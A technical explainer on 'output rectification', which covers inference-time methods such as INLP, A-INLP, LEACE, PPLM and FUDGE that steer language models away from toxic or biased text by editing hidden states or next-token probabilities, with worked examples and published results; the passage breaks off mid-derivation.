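# Output rectification: steering a language model by editing its representations or next-token probabilities

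## What output rectification is and where it acts on a model

Output rectification changes what a language model writes as it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To make the text less offensive or more cheerful, for example, someone can alter either those probabilities or the internal vector used to compute them.

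The term "output rectification" is uncommon. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase "rectifying the output space" of a model. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a review from Microsoft Research Asia, groups a family of methods under the heading "output rectification". Other researchers classify much the same methods as controllable generation, constrained decoding or inference-time alignment.

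### Why the idea arose

The first reason for steering a finished model was the expense of retraining it. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) proposed avoiding that cost by steering with a small attribute classifier, a model that estimates whether a text has some property. The main alternative at the time was a model such as CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and learned more than 50 control codes for kinds of text, all chosen before training began. Two years later the largest models had 175 billion parameters or more, and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) judged retraining increasingly out of reach for most researchers. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argued that if training takes hundreds of machines several weeks, it is impractical to repeat it each time someone finds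 a new bias.

The second reason was that researchers had started to measure two harms, toxicity and social bias, and found large amounts of both. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from English web text, had five language models each write 25 continuations per opening, and scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Even when the opening was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the model. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs from the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, lowered this chance only from 0.48 to 0.43. A model can produce offensive text by way of ordinary words, and some of the openings that led all the models to toxic text ended with a phrase as ordinary as "full of".

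To measure bias, Liang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to the next word after "He worked as a" and after "She worked as a". They counted a difference between the two sets of probabilities as bias at that point in the text. They also wanted to keep acceptable associations. For example, "surgery" should make "doctor" likely, whoever performs it. Their test set had 16,338 contexts, nearly all about gender and the rest about religion.

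Research on steering during generation has continued, though the goal is now often to match human preferences in general rather than to reduce toxicity. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), for example, reports that intervening at only 20% to 80% of tokens gives the best balance between alignment and efficiency.

### The definition, and two claims to test

Yi and colleagues use "output rectification" for methods that "directly post-process and modify the model's output vector or distribution" to control attributes of the text, such as toxicity, sentiment or an association with one gender. They sort alignment methods into plug-in methods, which change few or none of the model's parameters, and fine-tuning methods, which train the model itself.

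| Group | Method | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Parameter-efficient tuning | A small set of parameters, an added layer or a learned prompt |
| Plug-in | Output rectification | The output vector or the next-token probabilities, during generation |
| Plug-in | In-context learning | The instructions and examples in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, through training on approved examples |
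| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The weights, through training against a reward model that learned from ranked responses |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than a table makes them look. Yang and colleagues call their method rectification, but it adjusts a few of the model's own parameters during generation, and the 2023 review lists it under parameter-efficient tuning. That classification is right if output rectification must leave the weights unchanged. The review also describes output rectification as training-free. This is true of the base model, the one being steered, but other components often need training. Liu and colleagues fine-tune two additional language models to do the steering, and Dathathri and colleagues train a small classifier for some attributes.

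Yi and colleagues claim that output rectification works with any model, and so suits models that need a great deal of compute as well as black-box models, which people reach through an interface that hides the weights and internal vectors. They cite nothing for this, and it seems to conflict with their own definition, since a method that modifies an internal vector needs access to that vector. They also claim that output rectification has a limited effect and can significantly harm downstream performance, meaning how well the model does on other tasks. Their only citation for this is a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues about detoxifying models through further training. Both claims need checking against the experiments.

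### How a model arrives at one token

Call the text so far $c$. The model turns it into a hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. Every token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$ has a vector of its own, $e(w)$, and multiplying the two gives that token's raw score, its logit:

$$z(w) = e(w)^{\top} h$$

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

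$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z(w))}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(z(v))}$$

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Two properties of softmax matter for steering. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax also never gives a token zero probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced much bad machine text to this second property. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each get a little probability, but together they get too much, so text sampled from the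 full distribution drifts into nonsense. Searching for the most likely continuation instead made GPT-2 repeat phrases in loops.

The usual cure is truncation. The program keeps a set $S$ of likely tokens, gives the rest zero, and rescales:

$$P'(w \mid c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{\sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid c)} \quad \text{for } w \in S$$

In top-k sampling, $S$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. In nucleus (top-p) sampling, it is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it is larger when the model spreads probability over more tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) later gave a theoretical explanation of why such rules work. It showed that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability of occurring in the language. Temperature, another common setting, divides all logits by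 one number, and a number below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens.

Ordinary generation already changes the next-token distribution through truncation and temperature. These methods depend only on how probable tokens are, whereas output rectification changes a token's probability based on an attribute.

To see whether steering has damaged the prose, researchers mostly use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

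$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Liu and colleagues use the perplexity of steered text under a larger version of GPT-2 as a measure of fluency. Lower is usually better, but text that keeps repeating itself also has low perplexity because it is very predictable. Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text.

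### A toy case

Suppose that a model has only three candidates for the next token, with these probabilities:

- A: 0.5
- B: 0.3
- C: 0.2

Token A may be a harmless word in itself, like the "of" in "full of", but it tends to lead to unwanted text a few words later.

The unmodified model gives the unwanted token A a probability of 0.5, and the acceptable tokens B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ makes A more likely, because it drops C and rescales A and B to 0.625 and 0.375. Multiplying A's probability by 0.2 instead gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. B is still 1.5 times as likely as C, as in the base model. Adding the logarithm of 0.2, about −1.61, to A's logit has the same effect.

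The order of truncation and steering affects the result. With $k = 2$, truncating first and then steering leaves A at 0.25 and B at 0.75. Steering first drops A to third place, so truncation removes it and leaves B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. Liu and colleagues truncate first, using the base model's probabilities, so that steering cannot bring back a token from the unreliable tail.

The toy case assumes the factor of 0.2. Determining this factor is the hard part, and the methods differ mainly in how they do it.

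### Four things that resemble it

Prompting changes $c$. If a user adds "be polite", the model computes a new hidden state and new probabilities from it. Whether A's probability drops depends on how the model responds to the instruction, and the user has no number to set that controls the change. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates prompting from the two other kinds of control at generation time: manipulation of the model's internal representations, and decoding algorithms. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar division. Output rectification covers much of the last two categories, but it excludes some methods that the 2026 survey includes there, such as ROME, which rewrites some of a model's weights to change a stored fact, and decoding algorithms whose only purpose is speed.

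Fine-tuning changes the weights, so A would start from a lower probability in this context and probably in many similar ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes fine-tuning as the predominant approach to alignment. It takes a lot of compute once but adds none per token afterwards. Output rectification takes little compute up front but adds some for every token it changes, because the steering has to run again each time.

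A filter on finished text discards outputs that fail its test. In the toy case, half of all drafts would still go through A. Filters and steering can be used together. For example, Dathathri and colleagues discard steered samples that are too repetitive.

Choosing the best of several samples is the method most similar to output rectification. The program draws several complete responses from the unchanged model, scores them and keeps the best. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calls this sequence-level alignment, to distinguish it from token-level methods, which change next-token probabilities. It works well when the base model's responses vary enough. Four independent samples would all begin with A only about 6% of the time, for example. If A's probability were 0.99 instead, they would all begin with A 96% of the time, and there would usually be nothing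 better to choose. Steering the token probabilities can still help in that case if the factor is small enough. Some papers classify these methods differently, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* groups both kinds together as decoding-time methods.

### The two places for an edit

The chain from text to token runs through $h$ and then through the distribution, and an edit can come at either point.

An edit to the hidden state replaces $h$ with another vector $h'$ and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, so the new logits are $e(w)^{\top} h'$. Liang and colleagues do this with a matrix that removes from $h$ the part a classifier uses to tell one social group from another. Dathathri and colleagues edit an earlier part of the computation. They alter the stored keys and values, which are the model's internal record of earlier tokens, and then run the model again to get new logits.

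An edit to the next-token distribution leaves $h$ alone and gives each token a multiplier $m(w)$:

$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\, m(w)$$

In the toy case, $m$ was 0.2 for A and 1 for B and C. The crudest version is a swearword list, which sets $m = 0$ for every word on it. Most methods compute a new multiplier for each context, using an attribute classifier or how the predictions of two other language models differ.

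The first edit, replacing $h$ with $h'$, shifts each logit by $e(w)^{\top}(h' - h)$, so tokens with similar vectors move together. If B's vector lies close to A's, lowering A's logit this way lowers B's too. The second edit, multiplying token probabilities, can single out A, but it requires a separate estimate for each candidate token. The first edit requires access to the model's internals, while the second requires only its token probabilities. Yang and colleagues criticised both, arguing that optimising hidden states takes a lot of time and that changing the output distribution directly hurts fluency.

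## Removing an attribute from the hidden state by projection

A hidden state is a vector, a single list of numbers that encodes grammar, topic, tone and facts about the people in the text. Keeping a person's gender from affecting the next token requires finding and removing the part of the vector that encodes gender. One way is to train a simple classifier to predict gender from the vector, then delete the information the classifier used. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Null It Out* as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They built it for word vectors and text classifiers, and Liang and colleagues adapted it to text generation a year later.

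### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier for two groups has a weight vector $u$. It computes the score $u^{\top}x$ for an input vector $x$ and assigns a group according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. The nullspace of $u$ is the set of all vectors $x$ for which $u^{\top}x = 0$. These vectors all have the same score, so the classifier assigns them all to the same group.

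Projecting $x$ onto the nullspace means replacing it with the nearest vector in that set. If $u$ has length 1, the matrix that does this is

$$\Pi = I - uu^{\top}, \qquad \Pi x = x - (u^{\top}x)\,u$$

The formula subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $u$. For example, if $u = (1, 0)$, the vector $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$.

One projection disables one classifier, but a second classifier can often still predict gender from what remains. INLP therefore repeats the procedure:

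1. Collect vectors with known labels, such as words with male and female associations.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label.
3. Project all the vectors onto the nullspace of that classifier.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
5. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The successive projections combine into a single matrix, so editing a new vector takes one multiplication. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under standard training conditions, each new classifier's vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the combined matrix removes exactly the directions that the classifiers found. They also show that each projection changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along $u$. Two words with equally strong male associations therefore stay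 as far apart as before.

The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the projected vectors better than a rule that ignores the vectors. This property can hold for a whole dataset but not for a subset of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a collection of biographies can have it while gender remains predictable among the nurses. To reduce this problem in their classification experiments, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

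### Tests on word vectors, biographies and tweets

The first test used GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words with the strongest male association and the 7,500 with the strongest female association, measured along the direction from "she" to "he", plus 7,500 neutral words. Before projection, a linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy, which was almost inevitable because the labels came from a direction in the same space. After 35 rounds of projection, accuracy fell to 49.3%, which is chance level.

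The learned directions worked much better than directions chosen by hand. Removing ten learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions obtained by subtracting the vectors of paired words, such as "woman" and "man", cut it only to 80.7%. Much of the gender information in the vectors evidently lies outside the directions given by obviously gendered words.

The second test used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions. For each profession, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier got right, then combined the 28 differences into one figure by taking their root mean square. They tested three ways of turning a biography into a vector: word counts, averaged FastText word vectors, and the hidden state of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

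| Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, 300 rounds of projection halved the gap and cost nearly six points of accuracy.

In a third test, projection lowered accuracy much more when dialect was correlated with sentiment. The classifier had to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the researchers varied the share of each class written in African American English. When the shares were equal, projection lowered accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67, while the gap between the two groups of writers fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the original 0.84 must have come from using dialect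 as a shortcut. But 0.67 is well below the classifier's accuracy on balanced data, which suggests that projection also removed real information about sentiment.

In these classification tests, the researchers trained the final layer on the projected vectors, so it could adjust to the missing information. Output rectification does not allow this adjustment, because the base model's weights, including its token vectors, must stay fixed.

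### A-INLP: projecting at every token

Liang and colleagues call their version autoregressive INLP (A-INLP) because the model generates text one token at a time. Before generation starts, the method needs a list of bias-sensitive tokens and a projection matrix.

For gender, the list starts from ten word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". The researchers take the difference between the GloVe vectors in each pair and find the main directions shared by these differences. They then rank all tokens by how far their vectors extend along those directions. In their final setting, they keep 500 tokens, including "captain", "president", "midwife" and "socialite". They first tried GPT-2's own token vectors, but the male list then included "the", "in" and "of". The GloVe list for Islam contains words such as "terror", and five annotators judged 32% of its top-ranked words to be severely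 negative.

INLP computes the matrix using a linear classifier that predicts which social group a piece of text is about. This classifier was hard to get working on real text. Trained only on short templates such as "The woman was known for", it was 91.4% accurate on templates but 53.6% accurate on diverse sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources. Adding real sentences and sentence fragments to the training data raised accuracy on the diverse sentences to 63.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three classes. The remaining errors matter because INLP can only remove the signals that its classifiers find.

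The gender experiment used 80 rounds. A three-class classifier has three vectors instead of one, so 80 rounds could remove up to 240 of the 768 dimensions in the small GPT-2's hidden state.

During generation, A-INLP projects the hidden state $h$ before every token and computes a second next-token distribution from the result:

$$\hat{P}(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp\left(e(w)^{\top}\Pi h\right)}{\sum_{v \in V}\exp\left(e(v)^{\top}\Pi h\right)}$$

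The projection has to run every time because the text still contains "he" or "she", and the model computes each new hidden state from that text. The method then mixes the projected distribution with the original one:

$$P'(w \mid c) = \mu\,\hat{P}(w \mid c) + (1-\mu)\,P(w \mid c)$$

A mixing weight $\mu$ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a weight of 1 gives plain INLP. Liang and colleagues added the mixing after plain INLP made rare and irrelevant tokens likely and left some sensible ones with almost no probability. GPT-2's logits are close together, so a small change in the hidden state can reorder them.

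The weight can be one fixed number, or it can adapt to the context. For the adaptive version, let $V'$ be the bias-sensitive tokens among the model's $k$ most likely candidates, and let $q(w)$ measure how far token $w$ extends along the bias directions. Then

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_{w \in V'} P(w \mid c)\,q(w)}{\sum_{w \in V'} P(w \mid c)}$$

Suppose that $V'$ contains "doctor", with probability 0.3 and $q = 0.4$, and "nurse", with probability 0.1 and $q = 0.8$. The weight is $(0.12 + 0.08)/0.4 = 0.5$. If the two probabilities were 0.003 and 0.001, the weight would still be 0.5, because the formula divides by their sum. Liang and colleagues wanted the weight to be large when many of the likely tokens are bias-sensitive, but it measures how strongly gendered the sensitive candidates are on average, even if the model is very unlikely to choose any of them.

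### Results on GPT-2

The main benchmark was StereoSet, a set of contexts that each come with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. The language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal stereotype score is 50, as *FairPy* (Viswanath and Zhang, 2023) explains. A combined score equals the language modelling score when the stereotype score is 50, and shrinks as the stereotype score moves away from 50.

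| Topic | Method | Training of the projection | Language modelling | Stereotype | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-2 | none | 88.46 | 58.02 | 74.27 |
| Religion | INLP | 30 epochs | 82.83 | 55.91 | 73.04 |
| Religion | A-INLP | 30 epochs | 89.13 | 54.57 | 80.97 |
| Religion | INLP | 15 epochs | 86.64 | 50.16 | 86.36 |
| Religion | A-INLP | 15 epochs | 88.55 | 49.98 | 88.51 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | none | 93.28 | 62.67 | 69.65 |
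| Gender | A-INLP | first setting | 92.14 | 61.87 | 70.26 |
| Gender | A-INLP | second setting | 91.68 | 60.56 | 72.32 |

For religion, the best A-INLP result shows almost no preference for stereotypes and no loss in language modelling. However, plain INLP with the same 15 epochs of training already had a stereotype score of 50.16, so the mixing mostly recovered about two points of language modelling. The shorter training also did better than the longer one on stereotypes, which is odd because more rounds of projection gave fairer text and worse language modelling in a separate experiment by Liang and colleagues.

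For gender, the improvement was at most 2.1 points, which is weak evidence because the unmodified model's gender score differs by almost 15 points between two papers. Viswanath and Zhang report stereotype scores for the unmodified small GPT-2 of 47.91 for gender and 62.1 for religion. In their measurements, the model leans slightly against gender stereotypes, while Liang and colleagues found it leaning clearly towards them. The two teams may have scored different parts of StereoSet.

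A second measure, called regard, uses a classifier to rate how favourably a text portrays a person. The researchers had the model continue the same openings about men and about women, and compared the shares of positive, neutral and negative continuations. For openings about respect, the difference between men and women in the share of negative continuations fell from 0.160 to 0.003. For openings about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, but the difference in the share of positive continuations rose from 0.004 to 0.012. Equal regard does not rule out stereotypes, because a text can praise a man for his strength and a woman for her looks and get the same rating for both.

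Human readers noticed less of a change. Five annotators rated sentences about religious groups from 1 to 5, and average fairness rose from 3.93 for GPT-2 to 4.00 for A-INLP. Clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93, and content, meaning how realistic the text was, fell from 4.99 to 4.93. The effect was clearer for sentences with the same opening but different groups filled in, where the average difference in fairness ratings between groups fell from 0.74 to 0.59. These results suggest that A-INLP modestly reduced bias and made the text only slightly less readable.

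### When the attribute and the context overlap

A projection may not be able to remove the link between "man" and "doctor" without also weakening the link between "surgery" and "doctor".

Suppose the text is "The man performing surgery is a", the hidden state is $(2, 1)$, and the only candidates are "doctor", with token vector $(0.5, 1)$, and "nurse", with token vector $(-0.5, 1)$. The logits are 2 for "doctor" and 0 for "nurse", so "doctor" has a probability of 0.88. The bias classifier predicts gender from the direction $(1, 0)$. Projection changes the hidden state to $(0, 1)$, both logits become 1, and the probability of "doctor" falls to 0.50.

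If the whole first coordinate came from the word "man", 0.50 is the right answer. But suppose "man" and "surgery" each contributed 1. Removing only the contribution from "man" would leave $(1, 1)$, with logits of 1.5 and 0.5 and a probability of 0.73 for "doctor". The projection removed both contributions because it could not separate them.

Mixing does not solve this. A mixing weight of about 0.39 would bring "doctor" to 0.73 for the man. But if the same sentence is about a woman and "woman" contributes −1, this cancels the contribution of "surgery", so the hidden state is already $(0, 1)$ and "doctor" has a probability of 0.50 before any steering. Projection leaves this state unchanged, so every mixing weight also gives 0.50, although 0.73 is the right answer here too. Full projection gives the man and the woman the same probability but removes the information about surgery, while partial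 projection keeps some of that information for the man and still favours him.

How often this happens depends on the training data for the bias classifier. Liang and colleagues could not collect contexts in which only gender or religion differed between the classes, and they list this as an unsolved problem. In real text, sentences about men and women also differ in topic, and a linear classifier will use topic if it helps. They also observed that a more accurate bias classifier picks up more of the context, so projecting with it removes more of the context. The tweets showed the same effect, with accuracy falling most where dialect and sentiment were most closely linked.

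### How many directions to remove

Each removed direction may contain useful context, so it is better to remove few. Ravfogel and colleagues believed that gender takes up dozens or even hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that removing most of these directions was unnecessary.

Mean projection averages the vectors in each group and removes the direction between the two averages. If the averages differ by $(2, 1)$, projecting out a classifier's direction of $(1, 0)$ leaves a difference of $(0, 1)$, which the next classifier can use. Projecting out $(2, 1)$ removes the whole difference at once. INLP doesn't find this direction because it mostly uses support vector machines, whose direction depends mainly on the vectors near the boundary between the groups.

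On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced a two-group linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same level. The single projection also disturbed the space less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), mean projection replaced 8 and INLP replaced 43.

After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection hardly changed it. Most of the improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions rather than from removing gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed this by following one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, which gave an average correlation of 0.478 over 500 repetitions. Random projections alone gave 0.447.

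On the biographies, the two methods had similar accuracy, but neither consistently reduced the gender gap more. With word counts, mean projection cut the gap by 99% and INLP by 35%. With BERT, INLP cut it by 64% and mean projection by 52%. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, which can pull a group's average away from most of its members.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction is enough for two groups. It evaluates classifiers by their average loss, the convex measure of error that training minimises, rather than by their accuracy. It proves that a set of vectors is linearly guarded in this sense if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average loss cannot be lower than it would be if each vector were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input every time, so it can do no better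 than a constant guess.

The paper then derives the edit that equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two group averages, $\bar{h}$ the overall average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For two groups, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

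$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar{h})}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Like mean projection, LEACE moves each vector only along $\delta$. The two methods move vectors by different distances because only LEACE takes into account that some coordinates vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

These results suggest that A-INLP's 80 rounds were far too many, since mean projection would need only two directions for three classes. However, the published tests of mean projection were on word vectors and classifiers, and the two demonstrations in *LEACE* concern gender bias in BERT's vectors and how much language models rely on parts of speech. None of these experiments shows that GPT-2 would write better text with fewer directions removed.

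Removing fewer directions also does not separate "man" from "surgery" when the two overlap. A newer method, SPLINCE, addresses this by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label of a chosen task while keeping linear guardedness, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) writes this as two constraints on one matrix, which has to remove the attribute's covariance and leave the task's covariance unchanged. A matrix can satisfy both if the two signals lie in different directions, but not in the doctor example, where they lie in the same direction. SPLINCE is also harder to apply to text generation, because it needs a task label to protect and the next token can depend on almost anything in the text.

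### What linear guardedness does not cover

Even a perfect linear edit, which makes the average hidden state the same for both groups, can leave bias between individual contexts. A token's logit is a linear function of the hidden state, so after the edit "nurse" has the same average logit in contexts about men and in contexts about women. But Liang and colleagues measure bias as a difference between two matched contexts, and equal averages over thousands of contexts do not make the logits equal in each pair.

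Equal averages can also hide a consistent difference. If the logit of "nurse" is −1, −1 and 2 in three contexts about men, and 0 in every context about women, both averages are 0. Yet in a random pair of one context about a man and one about a woman, "nurse" has the higher logit in the woman's context two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that a linear score can rank one group above the other even when the group means are equal. It also distinguishes guardedness over the whole dataset from guardedness within each category of a task, which is the distinction behind the earlier problem with the nurses' biographies.

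Non-linear classifiers can recover much of what a projection hides. After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer, and it still identified a word's gender association with 85.0% accuracy. After mean projection, the figure was 81.6%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, also non-linear, did no better than chance on the INLP vectors, so recovery depends on the kind of classifier. The result matters most for edits to the early layers of a language model, because the later layers are non-linear networks. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which applies the edit at every layer in turn.

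*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a model's output can still reveal an attribute that has been linearly removed from the final hidden state, even though only a linear layer and a softmax follow that state. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the decisions of a classifier with only two labels cannot reveal the removed attribute. The proof fails for more than two labels, and the paper gives a counterexample.

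A version of it fits in two dimensions. Contexts about men have hidden states $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, in equal numbers, and contexts about women have $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so the vectors are linearly guarded in LEACE's sense, and LEACE would leave them as they are. A linear classifier could still label three of the four states correctly, but its average loss would be no lower than that of a constant guess. Now take a vocabulary of four tokens with these vectors:

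- Token 1: $(2, 2)$
- Token 2: $(-2, 2)$
- Token 3: $(-2, -2)$
- Token 4: $(2, -2)$

For the hidden state $(1, 1)$, the logits are 4, 0, −4 and 0, and softmax gives token 1 a probability of about 0.96. Each of the other three hidden states likewise makes its own token by far the most probable. Tokens 1 and 3 therefore appear almost only in text about men, and tokens 2 and 4 almost only in text about women, even though the hidden states pass LEACE's test for linear guardedness.

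Next-token prediction is a choice of this kind, with tens of thousands of labels instead of four. Earlier work had assumed that the final layer of a language model could not recover the attribute because that layer is linear, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the softmax makes the output nonlinear. They prove that token vectors can be arranged in a way that brings the attribute back, but not that the vectors in GPT-2 or any other real model are arranged that way. A bias classifier that performs at chance on the projected hidden states is therefore not enough to show that a projection has worked. Researchers have to compare the token probabilities in matched contexts, as Liang and colleagues did.

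## Reweighting tokens by Bayes' rule with an attribute classifier

Projection suits attributes that should have no effect on the text, such as a person's gender. To make a text formal, cheerful or harmless, the program instead has to favour tokens that lead to the wanted attribute. An attribute classifier can estimate which tokens those are. PPLM, the plug-and-play method of Dathathri and colleagues, uses the classifier to adjust the model's internal vectors. FUDGE, a later and much faster method, applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each token's probability by the classifier's estimate that the token will lead to the attribute.

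### PPLM and its cost

Call the model's stored record of earlier tokens, which PPLM edits, $H$, and the wanted attribute $a$. The method looks for a change $\Delta$ to the record that makes the attribute more probable according to the classifier. It starts from $\Delta = 0$ and repeats the update

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta}\log P(a \mid H+\Delta)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta}\log P(a \mid H+\Delta)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

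The gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction that raises the classifier's log-probability fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the gradient's length is normalised.

Each update needs a forward pass through the language model to get the classifier's score and a backward pass to get the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues make 3 to 10 updates per token, then run the model once more to get the new next-token distribution. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) puts PPLM's generation time at about 40 times the base model's.

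If the updates follow only the classifier, the text soon turns into nonsense that scores well. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize moving away from the original distribution, and then sample from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and original distributions.

They tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. Human raters judged whether the text had the intended topic or sentiment, and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

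| Method | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several GPT-2 samples | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM, one sample | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several samples | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient. For sentiment, choosing the best of several ordinary samples worked as well as using one PPLM sample, because GPT-2 often generates a positive or negative passage by chance. Choosing among ordinary samples also kept the text fluent.

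Detoxification reduced the share of toxic samples from 63.6% to 4.6% with openings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist text. With one-word openings, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

Dathathri and colleagues also tried raising the probabilities of topic words directly. Raters judged 35.7% of the resulting text to be on topic, compared with 47.8% of PPLM's text in the same evaluation, and the researchers concluded that shifting internal vectors works better than reweighting the output. But their reweighting favored only topic words that could come next, and PPLM's classifier scores the text after one more token, which is barely further ahead.

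### Bayes' rule for one token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, reweight tokens by where they lead. The name stands for "future discriminators for generation". Let $F(c)$ be the probability that a text beginning with $c$ will have the attribute once the base model has finished it, and write $cw$ for $c$ followed by the token $w$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid c, a) = P(w \mid c)\,\frac{F(cw)}{F(c)}$$

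$F(c)$ is the same for every candidate token, so the program can leave it out and rescale at the end:

$$P(w \mid c, a) \propto P(w \mid c)\,F(cw)$$

This is the general edit to the next-token distribution, with the multiplier $m(w)$ equal to $F(cw)$.

In the toy case, suppose that the attribute is "acceptable" and the classifier gives the three tokens values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Token | Base probability | Classifier value | Product | New probability |
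|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Counting drafts gives the same answer. Of 100 drafts by the base model, 50 begin with A, and 10 of those are acceptable. Another 30 begin with B and 20 with C, and 18 in each group are acceptable. A therefore begins 10 of the 46 acceptable drafts, or 22%.

The products sum to 0.46, which is $F(c)$, the chance that a draft from this point will be acceptable. Generating drafts and discarding the unacceptable ones would give the same distribution, but it would take about 2.2 drafts per success. For an attribute that appears once in a million texts, it would take about a million.

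### Why a perfect classifier gives exact samples

The probability of generating a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ this way is the product of its steps:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\,\frac{F(x_1 \dots x_i)}{F(x_1 \dots x_{i-1})}$$

The numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next one. Only the last numerator and the first denominator remain. The last numerator is $P(a \mid x)$, the probability that the finished text has the attribute. The first denominator is $P(a)$, the probability that a text from the base model has it. So the product equals

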